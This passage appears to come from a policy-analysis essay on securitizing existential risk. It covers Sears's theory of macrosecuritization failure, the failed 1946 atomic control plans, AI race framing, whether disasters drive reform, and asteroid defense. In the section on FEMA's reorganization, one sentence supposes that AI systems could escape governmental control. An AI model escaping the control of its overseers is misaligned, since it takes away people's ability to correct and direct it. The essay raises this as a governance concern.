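4. An audience whose consent matters accepts the claim, or at least does not resist the measures.

The number of deaths a danger causes does not determine whether it goes through these steps. In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Deogin (2024) imagines a coal plant near a border whose pollution kills ten people a year in the neighboring country. Nobody would expect that country to bomb the plant. But if a missile from across the border killed five people, bombing the launch site would be a realistic option.

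The speaker also has to convince the right audience. Vuori points out that an activist may persuade thousands of people without persuading anyone who can grant new powers. Wæver compares the attempt to raising a bet, because a leader who says that survival is at stake will find it hard to compromise later.

Wæver preferred "less security, more politics," because talk of survival tends to shut down debate. People who want to securitize existential risk are therefore using his theory for something he generally advised against.

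### When the threatened object is humanity

Wæver and Barry Buzan extended the theory in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations* (2009). In macrosecuritization, the threatened object is larger than a state. It can be a civilization or a way of life, as in the Cold War, or all of humanity, as in campaigns against nuclear weapons.

Buzan and Wæver noted that it is hard to find an audience for such claims. A president can ask Congress for emergency powers, but no world parliament can grant them on behalf of humanity. The speaker has to convince governments separately, especially the most powerful ones. Those governments may also distrust the speaker's motives. Vuori describes macrosecuritization by a state as a bid for the position of a major power, since it puts pressure on other states to respond.

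### Sears on why states fail to act

The Canadian scholar Nathan Sears did the most to connect this theory to existential risk. In *Existential security*, Sears (2020) proposed making the survival of humankind the aim of security policy, and warned that a national security approach could make existential threats worse. In his dissertation, defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022, he tried to explain why states so rarely protect humanity (Lecavalier and Stiles, 2023).

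Sears used the term "macrosecuritization failure" for cases in which someone with a reasonable claim to be heard warns of an existential threat to humanity and proposes a way out, but states do too little to remove the danger. He attributed this failure to two competing accounts of the threat that leaders face. In one, a technology threatens everyone, so the great powers should restrain themselves together. In the other, the threat is a rival who might get the technology first. When the great powers adopt the second account, each tries to get ahead, and the shared danger grows.

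The dissertation names three conditions that affect which story wins:

- how stable the distribution of power between states is
- how powerful the domestic groups promoting each story are, and what they want
- what political leaders believe about the threats

Sears examined three cases in depth: the attempt to control atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the negotiation of the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. He also drew on a wider set of ten cases, including climate change, biodiversity loss and the ozone hole. *Against Aschenbrenner* counts four of the ten as at least partly successful: the ozone treaty, nuclear non-proliferation, biological weapons, and warnings about nuclear winter (the global cooling that smoke from burning cities could cause).

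The successes are hard to explain with a simple version of the theory, because the United States and the Soviet Union were still bitter rivals when they agreed on non-proliferation in 1968 and on biological weapons in 1972. Sears's first condition may help explain these agreements, since the balance of power between the two countries was steadier by then than in 1946. But great powers can agree that something threatens humanity and still not trust each other enough to remove it. The biological weapons treaty had no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly built a huge weapons program after signing it.

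Ten cases are also too few to separate the effects of three conditions, and the AI case had no outcome yet when Sears wrote. Like Kingdon's framework, the theory is easy to fit to a case once the outcome is known, so it would be more useful if someone measured the conditions beforehand.

### The attempt to control atomic energy

The best-documented case is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace it from 1944, before anyone had tested a bomb. That year the physicist Niels Bohr met Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt, warned of an arms race, and urged them to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating. Neither took his advice. In September two senior American science officials, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, told the secretary of war that other countries could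 catch up within four years.

After Hiroshima, officials came to support international cooperation on atomic weapons. In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada jointly called for international action to prevent the destructive use of atomic energy (NIPP, *Struggling with The Bomb*, 2025). Secretary of State James Byrnes, who had been a hawk, accepted a cooperative plan once he realized that the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with the Soviets. In December Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy.

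A group of consultants led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer then wrote the most detailed American plan, the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They thought inspections alone would not work, because a country could divert material from a power program to bombs. They proposed a UN authority that would own the world's uranium and do all the dangerous work itself. It would spread its plants across several countries, so that if the system collapsed, no country would start far ahead in a race to build bombs.

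President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch changed it in important ways. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with a different proposal five days after Baruch's presentation.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of atomic work | UN authority owns all mines and all dangerous activities | UN authority runs the dangerous activities, while private companies mine and refine | States keep control but may not make atomic weapons |
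| American bombs | Handed over in phases once the authority exists | Handed over later, after a survey of Soviet resources | Destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| Protection against cheating | Plants spread among countries | Swift punishment, with no veto in the Security Council | Each country's own laws, with the veto kept |

Each government asked the other to take the first big risk. Baruch's proposal would have required the Soviet Union to reveal its resources while the United States still had its bombs and could walk away with little to lose. The United States would have had to disarm early under Gromyko's proposal and trust the Soviet Union to punish its own violators.

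In December 1946, ten members of the UN commission voted for the Baruch Plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which effectively ended it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, which surprised most American intelligence and military planners. Together, the United States and the Soviet Union had more than 10,000 atomic and hydrogen bombs by 1959, up from fewer than 20 in 1947.

### Was rivalry to blame?

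A leader can believe that an arms race might destroy her country and still refuse to sign a treaty. Suppose she puts the chance of destruction at 20 percent with an arms race, 5 percent with a treaty that both sides keep, and 40 percent if the rival signs and then cheats. Signing is safer only if the chance of cheating is below about 43 percent.

Now suppose her advisers convince her that a cheating rival would be twice as dangerous, so the 40 percent becomes 80. She should then sign only if the chance of cheating is below 20 percent, even though she fears the arms race as much as before. Sears describes this effect, in which fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared danger.

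Events in early 1946 gave the American and Soviet governments reasons to distrust each other. Canada exposed a Soviet spy ring, the Soviet Union missed a deadline to withdraw its troops from Iran, and Churchill gave his "Iron Curtain" speech. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by mid-1946 the American administration had given up hope of an agreement and was negotiating for propaganda. They think the Soviets were doing much the same.

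But they also call the failure overdetermined, meaning that it had more than enough causes. Some of the causes were domestic. Baruch may have rewritten the plan partly to be seen as its author and partly to protect private business. Historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, so it is hard to say whether a better American offer would have succeeded.

The leaders may never have accepted that the bomb threatened humanity. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears, and its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, describes Truman as only half persuaded and finds no sign that Stalin ever considered the idea. If so, scientists and some officials recognised the threat early, but the people who could act on it did not. By the time the danger was widely accepted, armies and alliances already depended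 on the bomb.

The political scientist Florian Rabitz argues that countries have trouble agreeing on robust rules for a new technology because nobody knows what it will do and some countries are far ahead of others. This explanation does not depend on how leaders describe the threat. It fits 1946, when only one country had the bomb, and suggests that cooperation should become easier as others catch up, as long as the technology has not become too entrenched to control.

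### Who would have to be persuaded

Sears's theory gives different answers from accounts centered on domestic politics, although it includes domestic groups among its conditions.

| Question | Accounts centered on domestic politics | Sears's theory |
|---|---|---|
| What starts a change? | A shock, an election, or a shift in power between organized groups | Great powers agree that a danger threatens all of them |
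| Who decides? | Legislators, agencies and courts | The leaders of the great powers and their security advisers |
| What blocks it? | Veto points, lack of attention, and groups that would lose money | Fear that a rival will gain |
| Where does effort do most? | Elections, coalitions and legislatures | Leaders, security establishments, and talks between rivals |

An advocate who accepts Sears's account would spend little time lobbying backbenchers and might instead brief defense officials or help scientists from rival countries meet. The Harvard biochemist Paul Doty, who had worked on the atomic bomb, did this kind of work for decades. He traveled to Russia 42 times to build relationships with Soviet scientists and discuss ways to avoid nuclear war, and he advised three presidents. Harvard Kennedy School's *Inside Kennedy School's long fight* says that Doty's ideas contributed to the Anti-Ballistic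 Missile Treaty of 1972. The school may overstate the role of a professor from its own university, but the treaty does show that countries can agree to limit weapons while they are still rivals.

The United States and the Soviet Union repeatedly reached agreements on nuclear risks. *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability* (2024) lists test bans, limits on missiles, and bans on nuclear weapons in orbit, in Antarctica and on the seabed. Both countries also signed conventions on nuclear accidents soon after Chernobyl. These agreements were far more modest than the 1946 plans for international control of atomic energy, and none removed the danger of nuclear war. Modest agreements are worth having when a risk can be reduced in stages, but they would help less if a single AI system could cause an irreversible catastrophe.

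Domestic politics probably matters more for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Governments funded and controlled early nuclear technology, but private companies develop most AI, so leaders who agreed on limits would still have to impose them on powerful firms. Zaidi and Dafoe point out other differences that make AI harder to control. AI is already spread through the economy and is harder to inspect. Its military value also has no obvious ceiling, whereas a country that can reliably retaliate gains little from more warheads. But they also wrote in 2021 that the great powers knew more about each other than in 1946 and had fewer directly opposed interests.

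### Who speaks for humanity?

In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) worry about what the great powers would do if they agreed that something threatened humanity. The countries that already dominate world politics would probably decide what protecting humanity requires. This could create a "global security elite" that pursues its own interests while claiming to serve everyone's.

Hobson and Corry also distinguish threats from risks. A threat is direct and looming, like an army at the border, and the emergency ends when the army leaves. A risk is only a possibility of future harm, so officials may never be able to say the emergency is over. Their main example is Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis," in which he considers constant worldwide surveillance as a way to stop anyone from using a technology that could destroy civilization.

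The Baruch Plan illustrates their concern. *Addressing Humanity's failure to establish Existential Security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) quotes Baruch telling the UN commission that it faced "a choice between the quick and the dead." He spoke for humanity, but his plan let the United States keep its nuclear monopoly through the early stages, which gave Soviet officials reasonable grounds for suspicion.

Lewis-Jones suggests that states could get around the problem by protecting humanity out of national interest. Nuclear war, for example, would destroy the countries that fought it. In one set of 15 war games about a conflict over Taiwan, three ended in large nuclear exchanges with hundreds of millions of casualties. On this view, no new global authority has to speak for humanity, because each government can reach the same conclusion by itself. But powerful states would still have the most influence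 over the terms of that protection.

Power is also concentrated when existential risk is left to normal politics, since a few governments and companies already make decisions that endanger everybody. The practical answer is probably to limit what officials can do in humanity's name. An agreement can restrict a specific activity, such as training AI models above a certain size, instead of authorizing general surveillance. It can also expire unless governments renew it, and give smaller countries a vote on renewal.

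### Treating the threat as permanent

A different objection is that states can't accept the idea of humanity ending. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, argue that the system of sovereign states rests on the assumption that time will go on indefinitely, so anyone who says that humanity's time may be running out implies that the system has to change. Policymakers avoid this conclusion by "eternalizing" the threat, treating it as something humanity can live with forever. Uchaev and Kvartalnov trace this in the atomic debates of the 1940s and the climate negotiations of 1987 to 1992.

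They conclude that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded, whereas a less strict view counts non-proliferation as a partial success. The two views differ mostly on whether success means managing a danger or ending it.

Simple self-interest could produce the same behavior. If nuclear deterrence has a 1 percent chance of failing each year, the chance is about 4 percent over a four-year presidential term and 63 percent over a century. Every president can reasonably hope that any failure will happen under another president. The lock-in article makes this argument and adds survey evidence. Many Americans and Russians have thought that nuclear war might well kill them, but most did not name it among their country's biggest problems, apparently because it seemed distant and they could do nothing about it.

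The two explanations have different implications. If the obstacle is a deep assumption about time, advocates may have to change how leaders think about the state itself. If the obstacle is short terms in office, it should shrink when the danger is near.

### Starting a race

The most serious objection in the case of AI is that security officials will respond to the warning by trying to build the technology first. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay arguing that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that the United States must win the race to build it. Deogin counted 31 mentions of "national security" in it and six of "humanity." Word counts are weak evidence of an essay's influence, but Aschenbrenner's main fear in the essay is clearly that China will steal the technology or build it first.

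Deogin argues that such writing helps create the race it describes. Once leaders think supremacy is essential to survival, they will race even if nobody is close behind. The Manhattan Project is a partial precedent, since the German program that helped prompt it never got far.

Security framing can also weaken ordinary regulation. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) found that major AI companies used this framing when the US government asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Amazon, for example, wrote that technological dynamism and open markets would best serve national security. Officials who equate leading in AI with national security may see a testing requirement that delays a model by three months as helping China.

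*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) takes the opposite view and calls national security the most effective framework for dealing with AI. Some of its proposals would restrain development. Governments would track AI chips to keep them from rogue actors, and would deter each other from dangerous projects by threatening sabotage, which the paper calls "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction." A security approach therefore does not have to mean building faster. But the strategy also calls for more domestic chip manufacturing to stay competitive. The threat of sabotage carries its own risk, since a government whose data center was sabotaged might retaliate.

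Avoiding the word "security" would not prevent a race either. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) describes work that emphasizes the role of prestige in the space race, and AI companies have their own reasons to hurry, with billions of dollars at stake. Advocates also cannot keep defense ministries from taking an interest in AI. But defense officials, like legislators, have less reason to race if they think nobody could control the result, and more reason to find out whether their Chinese counterparts are worried too.

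## What disasters have done to policy

Disasters play a part in almost every model of policy change, and some people worried about AI expect little policy change without one. There have been many disasters, so researchers can check how often reform followed and whether it addressed the cause.

### Birkland's focusing events

Kingdon used "focusing event" loosely, to cover disasters, symbols that suddenly caught on, and even a policymaker's personal experiences. Thomas Birkland narrowed the term in 1997 so that researchers could measure it. DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *During Disaster*, quote his definition, which has four parts:

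- The event is sudden and fairly rare.
- It does harm, or shows that harm could happen.
- The harm falls, or could fall, on a particular area or group of people.
- Policymakers and the public learn about it at almost the same time.

The definition covers many warning shots, because an event can meet it without hurting anybody. It fits slower dangers badly. DeLeo and colleagues argue that even Covid-19 falls outside it, because experts had expected a pandemic, the disease was not confined to one area, and the crisis unfolded over a long period.

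Birkland's *After Disaster* compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. The 1989 oil spill from the tanker Exxon Valdez had a large effect. Pictures of oiled animals in the Alaskan wilderness angered people across the country, and environmental groups testified in Congress more often than before. Oil companies testified less, and when they did, they discussed spills in general. Congress had been deadlocked over oil spill legislation for years, but it passed a strong law in 1990.

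After the accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry was much more willing to testify. The accident did no visible damage, so the industry could present it as proof that its backup systems worked. Gwern expects near misses to reassure people in this way.

Earthquakes and hurricanes do obvious damage, but few people outside the professions that deal with disasters campaign for protection against them. The best time to make a town safer is while people are rebuilding it, which is also when they most want to get back to normal. Birkland concludes in *Lessons of Disaster* that awareness turns into policy only when the media cover the event, a large part of the public cares, advocacy groups exist, and somebody has policy ideas ready.

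In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, Birkland (2019) thinks that a disaster can break a deadlock or speed up a trend, but needs what Kingdon called an "accompaniment," such as an idea already in circulation. He originally thought that a disaster would make its own causes clearer and so narrow the debate, a theory he now calls incomplete at best. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School, for example, people blamed guns, video games, music, parents and a lack of funding for schools. Congress passed tougher penalties and more money for school security, which were among the few remedies it had the power and the votes to adopt.

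### New laws without much learning

A new law after a disaster doesn't prove that anyone learned from the disaster. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many such laws just increase funding for existing programs, with no review of whether those programs work.

The response to the attacks of September 11, 2001 shows that governments can make major policy changes long before an investigation is complete. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act within weeks, and conservatives had wanted many of its provisions for years. Congress then created the Department of Homeland Security in late 2002. The commission that investigated the attacks started work more than a year after them and published its report in 2004.

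The Department of Homeland Security, created after the September 11 attacks, absorbed the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which helps states and towns deal with disasters. Birkland argues in *Disasters, Catastrophes, and Policy Failure in the Homeland Security Era* that nothing about the attacks called for this. Emergency services in New York and at the Pentagon had performed reasonably well under terrible conditions, and the more obvious failures were in areas such as intelligence and immigration control. FEMA was already in decline, and the reorganization shifted its attention further toward terrorism and away from natural hazards. In 2006, the year after Hurricane Katrina hit New Orleans, Congress gave FEMA back some of the functions it had lost.

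Katrina might have overwhelmed the older FEMA too, so nobody can say how much of the failure the reorganization caused. But the case is a reason to doubt that a moderate AI disaster would make governments safer in general. A government that reorganized to counter AI-assisted terrorism could become worse at noticing that its own AI systems were escaping control.

### Eighty-five countries

Case studies can't show how often disasters lead to reform, because researchers tend to study famous disasters. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) avoids part of this problem by comparing 85 countries, whether or not a dramatic disaster had happened there.

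All 85 countries had reported to the United Nations on their progress under a 2005 agreement to reduce disaster risk. Each country scored itself from 1 to 5 on 22 activities, in areas such as early warning and education. Nohrstedt and colleagues measured policy change as the difference between a country's average score in 2007–2011 and its average in 2011–2015.

They then checked whether scores rose more in countries that had suffered more from natural hazards in 2007–2011. They compared the number of events, deaths, people affected and economic losses with each country's long-term average, because a flood that is routine in Bangladesh would be exceptional somewhere else, and exceptional events are the ones that are supposed to cause reform.

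There was no meaningful association. The correlations were very weak and slightly negative, even after adjustments for national income, starting scores and type of hazard. The table shows countries with unusually high losses.

| Country | Economic losses compared with its 30-year average | Change in policy score |
|---|---|---|
| Thailand | 8.1 times | Close to 0 |
| New Zealand | 7.7 times | Close to 0 |
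| Chile | 5.5 times | +0.85 |
| Malaysia | 5.2 times | Close to 0 |
| Japan | 3.4 times | 0 |

Chile had the second-largest improvement in the sample. Swaziland had the largest, a rise of 1.55 points, although natural hazards there had affected fewer people than usual.

About three-quarters of all the countries reported some progress. The countries were all taking part in the same UN program, and its agreed goals and regular reports may have improved their policies more than the disasters did. They may also have graded themselves more generously over time.

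### What averages can't show about extreme events

The scores are a rough measure because officials graded their own governments and because a general score for disaster policy can miss a major reform in one sector. Japan's score did not change after the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, even though the country replaced its nuclear regulator in 2012. The study also compared each country's policies only with its own disasters. Germany had no nuclear accident in 2011, but it decided that year to close all its reactors because of the accident in Japan.

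Many of the events were also fairly small. Australia, for example, counts as having unusually high fatalities with 21 deaths, almost three times its long-term average.

The study's most important limit for existential risk is that it could easily miss a strong effect that occurs only after the very worst disasters, because it averages those few cases with many milder ones. Suppose that 40 of the 85 countries had a worse period than usual, and that five of those had a disaster so shocking that it raised their scores by half a point. The average for the 40 would rise by only about 0.06 points. Scores varied so much between countries that chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 0.1 points between two groups of this size.

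The study is good evidence that ordinary disasters do not reliably lead to reform. It is much less relevant to an event unlike anything a country has experienced, which is what most people mean by an AI warning shot. For such events, researchers have to rely on a handful of cases.

### Three nuclear accidents

On March 28, 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partially melted down. About 140,000 people left the area, many of them frightened by conflicting official statements. The small releases of radiation had no detectable effect on anyone's health, according to the *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC still made sweeping changes to operator training, emergency planning and its own oversight. By the end of the year, the industry had also set up an institute to inspect plants and compare their performance.

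Other governments followed the accident closely and changed some of their own rules, but did not seek a treaty. No radiation had harmed another country, and the United States could fix the problems by itself. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-affiliated body for nuclear matters, started offering voluntary safety reviews in 1982.

A reactor at Chernobyl exploded on April 26, 1986, spreading fallout across Europe. The Soviet government said nothing until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. Soviet authorities eventually moved more than 300,000 people. In September, the IAEA's member states adopted two conventions. The one on early notification of nuclear accidents took effect a month later and has 136 parties, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident (Early Notification Convention)*.

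Both conventions are narrow. The *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) requires a country to warn others about an accident if radioactive material might cross a border and could affect their safety. It covers reactors, fuel plants, waste and several other uses, but does not list nuclear weapons. The IAEA's *Convention on Assistance in the Case of a Nuclear Accident* deals with emergency help and lets each country decide whether to help and on what terms. Neither convention made any reactor safer, and governments did not adopt a convention on the safety of power plants until 1994.

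The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same top severity rating as Chernobyl, but the IAEA's members responded with only a non-binding action plan. Most of the harm stayed within Japan. The early warning treaty was also already in place, so a new treaty had no equally simple gap to fill.

### Covid-19 and the Pandemic Agreement

Covid-19 did far more harm than all three nuclear accidents combined, but the international response has taken much longer. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) decided in December 2021 to negotiate a new agreement and adopted it on May 20, 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding and as the world's first Pandemic Agreement.

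The WHO Pandemic Agreement doesn't bind anyone yet, because countries cannot sign it until they finish an annex on sharing pathogens. The annex is supposed to get samples and genetic data to researchers quickly, and give countries fair access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The United States is not taking part, and the agreement gives WHO no direct power to enforce it.

Negotiators missed their first deadline for the annex, in May 2026. The next month, WHO's *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026) asked heads of government to help finish it. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that a five-day session in September ended without consensus on matters as basic as which pathogens the annex should cover. The mood was calm, and a few delegations said everyone had agreed there was no reason to rush.

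Cullinan's *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks* (2026) reports that France's global health ambassador, Anne-Claire Amprou, joined the leadership of the talks in November. WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives the new target as May 2027, more than seven years after the pandemic began.

Governments moved faster when they could amend existing rules. They revised the International Health Regulations, which govern how countries report outbreaks, in 2005 after the SARS epidemic and again in 2024 after Covid-19.

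### Did the money for preparedness last?

Shulman and Thornley found that the United States provided little new money to begin with. The government has since ended some of the work it did fund. In August 2025, the US health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million, although mRNA technology had produced some of the first Covid-19 vaccines.

The longer record of preparedness for natural disasters is not encouraging. Birkland reports in *Lessons of Disaster* that between 1988 and mid-1996, federal grants under the main program for reducing future damage came to less than 2 percent of general disaster relief. A community could get one only after it had suffered a disaster.

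FEMA tried to correct this in 1997 with Project Impact, which helped towns protect themselves in advance. When an earthquake shook Seattle in February 2001, supporters credited the program with keeping the damage small. The Bush administration ended it that year, saying it was ineffective, and members of Congress failed to restore $25 million for it. Birkland explains that the program was too new to have firm evidence behind it, that FEMA's director had created it without a mandate from Congress, and that few local supporters fought for it. Politicians also gain more from relief than from prevention, as Healy and Malhotra's voting research would predict.

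Nuclear safety reforms have lasted better. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Improved Plant Safety Performance* lists at least two resident inspectors at every plant site and immediate reporting of serious events. The industry's own institute has also survived, probably because an accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. Unlike Project Impact, these arrangements have permanent staff and companies with a reason to keep them, so their survival fits the theory of policy feedback.

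### Five conditions for an agreement

AI governance researchers have used cases like these to propose five conditions under which a shock is likely to produce an international agreement: a trusted institution already exists, the cause is clear, the harm crosses borders, governments' political interests are aligned, and a solution is available. This is a rough assessment of the four cases.

| Condition | Three Mile Island | Chernobyl | Fukushima | Covid-19 |
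|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing institution | IAEA | IAEA | IAEA | WHO |
| Clear cause | Yes | Yes | Yes | Disputed |
| Serious harm across borders | No | Yes | Little | Yes |
| Aligned politics | No | Yes, eventually | No | Partly |
| Available solution | For national rules | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| **Result** | No treaty | Two conventions | Non-binding plan | Binding agreement, not in force |

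Chernobyl is the only one of the four cases that meets every condition, and it led to the fastest agreement. This is weak evidence for the conditions, because they came from studying these same cases and were bound to fit them fairly well. Five yes-or-no conditions can combine in 32 ways, so four cases can't show which of the five matter.

An institution existed in all four cases, for example, so having one cannot explain why the results differed. The argument for institutions rests on imagining Chernobyl without the IAEA. The Soviet Union already belonged to the agency, whose staff knew nuclear engineering and treaty drafting and could start from voluntary guidelines on notification and assistance from 1984 and 1985. Without such a body, governments would probably have needed longer. The Law of the Sea took nine years to negotiate, and even the treaty banning landmines, which was unusually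 fast, took 14 months.

The biggest problem with "aligned politics" is that people may be able to recognize it only after an agreement is reached. In early May 1986, during the Cold War, the Soviet Union was playing down the Chernobyl accident, and few observers would have said its interests aligned with Sweden's. People can see the alignment now because the treaties followed. If alignment can only be recognized this way, it can't help anyone predict an agreement.

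Covid-19 also fits the list of conditions poorly. People still argue about whether the virus came from an animal or a laboratory, and rivalry between the United States and China made cooperation harder, but most of the world's governments adopted a binding text. Someone defending the conditions could answer that the agreement is weak and unfinished. That may be fair, but then researchers should define success before they look at the cases.

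These cases are also famous, well-documented events, and Birkland admits that disaster scholars in general may be choosing cases by their outcome. A fairer test would take every accident or epidemic above a certain size over several decades and judge the conditions from documents written at the time, before checking which events led to agreements. If an institution already existed in nine out of ten successes and nine out of ten failures, advocates would learn that having one doesn't predict success.

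Until somebody does this, the five conditions are most useful as a list of things to prepare. An AI disaster would probably fall short on several of them. Investigators might struggle to tell whether the model, its operator or an attacker was responsible, and AI has no equivalent of the IAEA.

### Which models the evidence favors

The simplest theory, that governments fix the cause of a disaster after it happens, predicts policy poorly. The Friedman model also requires somebody to have a proposal ready, which Nohrstedt and colleagues did not measure. The IAEA's guidelines and the PATRIOT Act both fit this model. But it is better at explaining whose proposals are adopted after a shock than whether they make people safer.

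The Three Mile Island accident supports the theories in which change builds slowly. Critics had already broken up the old policy monopoly by 1979, and the accident added to a shift that was under way. Reactions to the accident also fit the advocacy coalition framework, since opponents of nuclear power saw it as a disaster and supporters saw it as a successful test of safety equipment.

Theories based on interests and vetoes explain the international cases best. Governments give up very little by promising to warn their neighbors about radiation, and that treaty took five months. The pathogen annex affects who gets vaccines and on what terms, so it creates winners and losers, and negotiators need broad agreement among WHO's members. A treaty limiting AI development or dangerous biological research would also impose large losses on particular companies and countries, so it would probably progress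 as slowly as the annex unless the shock were much worse than Covid-19.

The evidence also gives some support to expert-led precaution, because most of the 85 countries reported progress under a routine UN program whether or not disaster had struck. This support is weak because the countries assessed their own progress.

For existential risk, the content of the Chernobyl treaties may matter more than their speed. Governments agreed within months on how to respond to the next accident, but a treaty on preventing one took eight years. Early warning and emergency aid are of little use against a catastrophe that nobody survives. Advocates who are counting on a warning shot would therefore have to get prevention into the first agreement, when governments mostly want something quick and cheap.

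## Precautions adopted before a disaster

Governments have sometimes agreed on precautions before a catastrophe, so mass harm is not necessary for policy change. They search for dangerous asteroids, have phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and have agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of Antarctica and orbit. But most of these precautions were fairly cheap, and progress on an equally cheap one against engineered pandemics has been slow for more than 15 years.

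### Asteroid defense

In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez and several colleagues proposed that an asteroid had hit the Earth, filled the sky with dust, and killed off the dinosaurs. NASA held a workshop on the danger of asteroid impacts the next year, but had no lasting program to search for asteroids until 1998.

In 1991 the House science committee told NASA to study how to find and deflect asteroids. The committee reasoned that a large impact was extremely unlikely but would do so much damage that it was prudent to prepare for one. *Death of US Congressman George E. Brown* (Morrison, 1999) gives much of the credit to Brown, who had a physics degree and chaired the committee for many years. At a 1993 hearing, Brown conceded that no member of Congress had ever lost a constituent to an asteroid.

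NASA proposed six new telescopes, which would have cost about $50 million to build and $10 million to $15 million a year to run. Landis, Johnson and Fast recount in *NASA’s Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* that nobody built the network. Then, in July 1994, pieces of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks that amateurs could see through small telescopes. The next month, NASA (1994) announced a committee, chaired by one of the comet's discoverers, to plan a search, as Congress had directed.

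In 1998 Congress directed NASA to find 90 percent of near-Earth objects at least a kilometer wide within ten years. NASA reached 90 percent by the end of 2010, mostly with refurbished telescopes. A search like this reduces uncertainty about impacts more than it reduces the physical danger. Suppose there are 1,000 large asteroids, each equally likely to hit the Earth this century. If astronomers track 900 of them and find that none will hit, the estimated risk falls to a tenth of its original level.

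In 2005 Congress set a harder target of finding 90 percent of objects at least 140 meters wide by 2020, but provided no money for the search. *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%* (Dreier, 2019) attributes years of slow progress to this lack of funding. By April 2025 NASA had found about 45 percent of the objects, according to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA’s Implementation and Management of Its Planetary Defense Strategy* (2025).

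### Where the asteroid money came from

Annual US spending on planetary defense rose from $3.3 million in 2008 to $137.8 million in 2023, or about 40 cents per American. Alarming events don't explain the timing very well. The first large increase came after the Obama administration decided to send astronauts to an asteroid and needed to find a suitable one. In its 2014 budget request, NASA asked to double search funding because it now wanted to move a small asteroid into orbit around the Moon. A meteor had injured more than 1,000 people in the Russian city of Chelyabinsk in February 2013, but NASA tied its request to the astronaut mission.

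Local interests helped too. Congress began funding the Double Asteroid Redirection Test (DART) before NASA asked for the money, probably because of legislators from Maryland, where a university laboratory needed a new spacecraft to build. In September 2022, DART crashed into Dimorphos, a small asteroid that orbits a larger one, and shortened the time Dimorphos takes to complete an orbit by about 33 minutes. The Planetary Society's *DART, NASA's test to stop an asteroid from hitting Earth* puts the project's cost at $324.5 million.

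This pattern fits Kingdon's account of how advocates attach their solution to a problem that officials already have. The asteroid search got money when it helped NASA with astronauts, and DART did when it helped a laboratory keep its engineers. The NEO Surveyor space telescope offered no such benefit. It repeatedly lost competitions to missions with more scientific value, and moved ahead only once planetary defense had its own budget line.

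NEO Surveyor is designed to detect the heat of asteroids that are too dark to find easily by reflected light. Funding problems raised its estimated cost from $1 billion to $1.6 billion and delayed its planned launch from 2026 to 2028. JPL's *NASA’s Next-Gen Near-Earth Asteroid Space Telescope Takes Shape* (2026) gives September 2027 as the earliest launch date. The telescope should help NASA reach the 90 percent target 10 to 12 years after launch, nearly two decades late. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA’s Asteroid-Hunting Telescope on Track for 2027 Launch* (2025) reports that NASA would need at least 30 years without it.

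Opposition can't easily explain the delay, because asteroid monitoring has almost no opponents. About 60 percent of Americans call it a top priority for NASA, and both parties support it in Congress. Yet the NASA Office of Inspector General found in May 2025 that one full-time civil servant was overseeing the planetary defense office, with help from one contractor. Wiener's theory of rare catastrophes predicts this kind of neglect, though this case is mild, since the government did eventually find nearly all the largest asteroids.

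### The first real alert

The system's first serious test was 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 meters wide that a telescope in Chile spotted on December 27, 2024. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN), which links observatories and space agencies, has to issue a notification when the chance of an impact exceeds 1 percent. In late January 2025, the chance of an impact in December 2032 passed that threshold, and IAWN issued its first formal notification (IAWN 2025). Under the agreed procedure, a United Nations office passes the warning on to member states, and a second group of space agencies considers possible missions.

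The estimated chance of impact peaked at 3.1 percent, then fell to 0.004 percent by February 23, according to IAWN's final notification. This rise and fall is normal. If astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere on a line 100 Earths long, and the Earth is on that line, the chance of a hit is about 1 percent. If better observations shorten the line to 32 Earths and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to about 3 percent. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to almost nothing.

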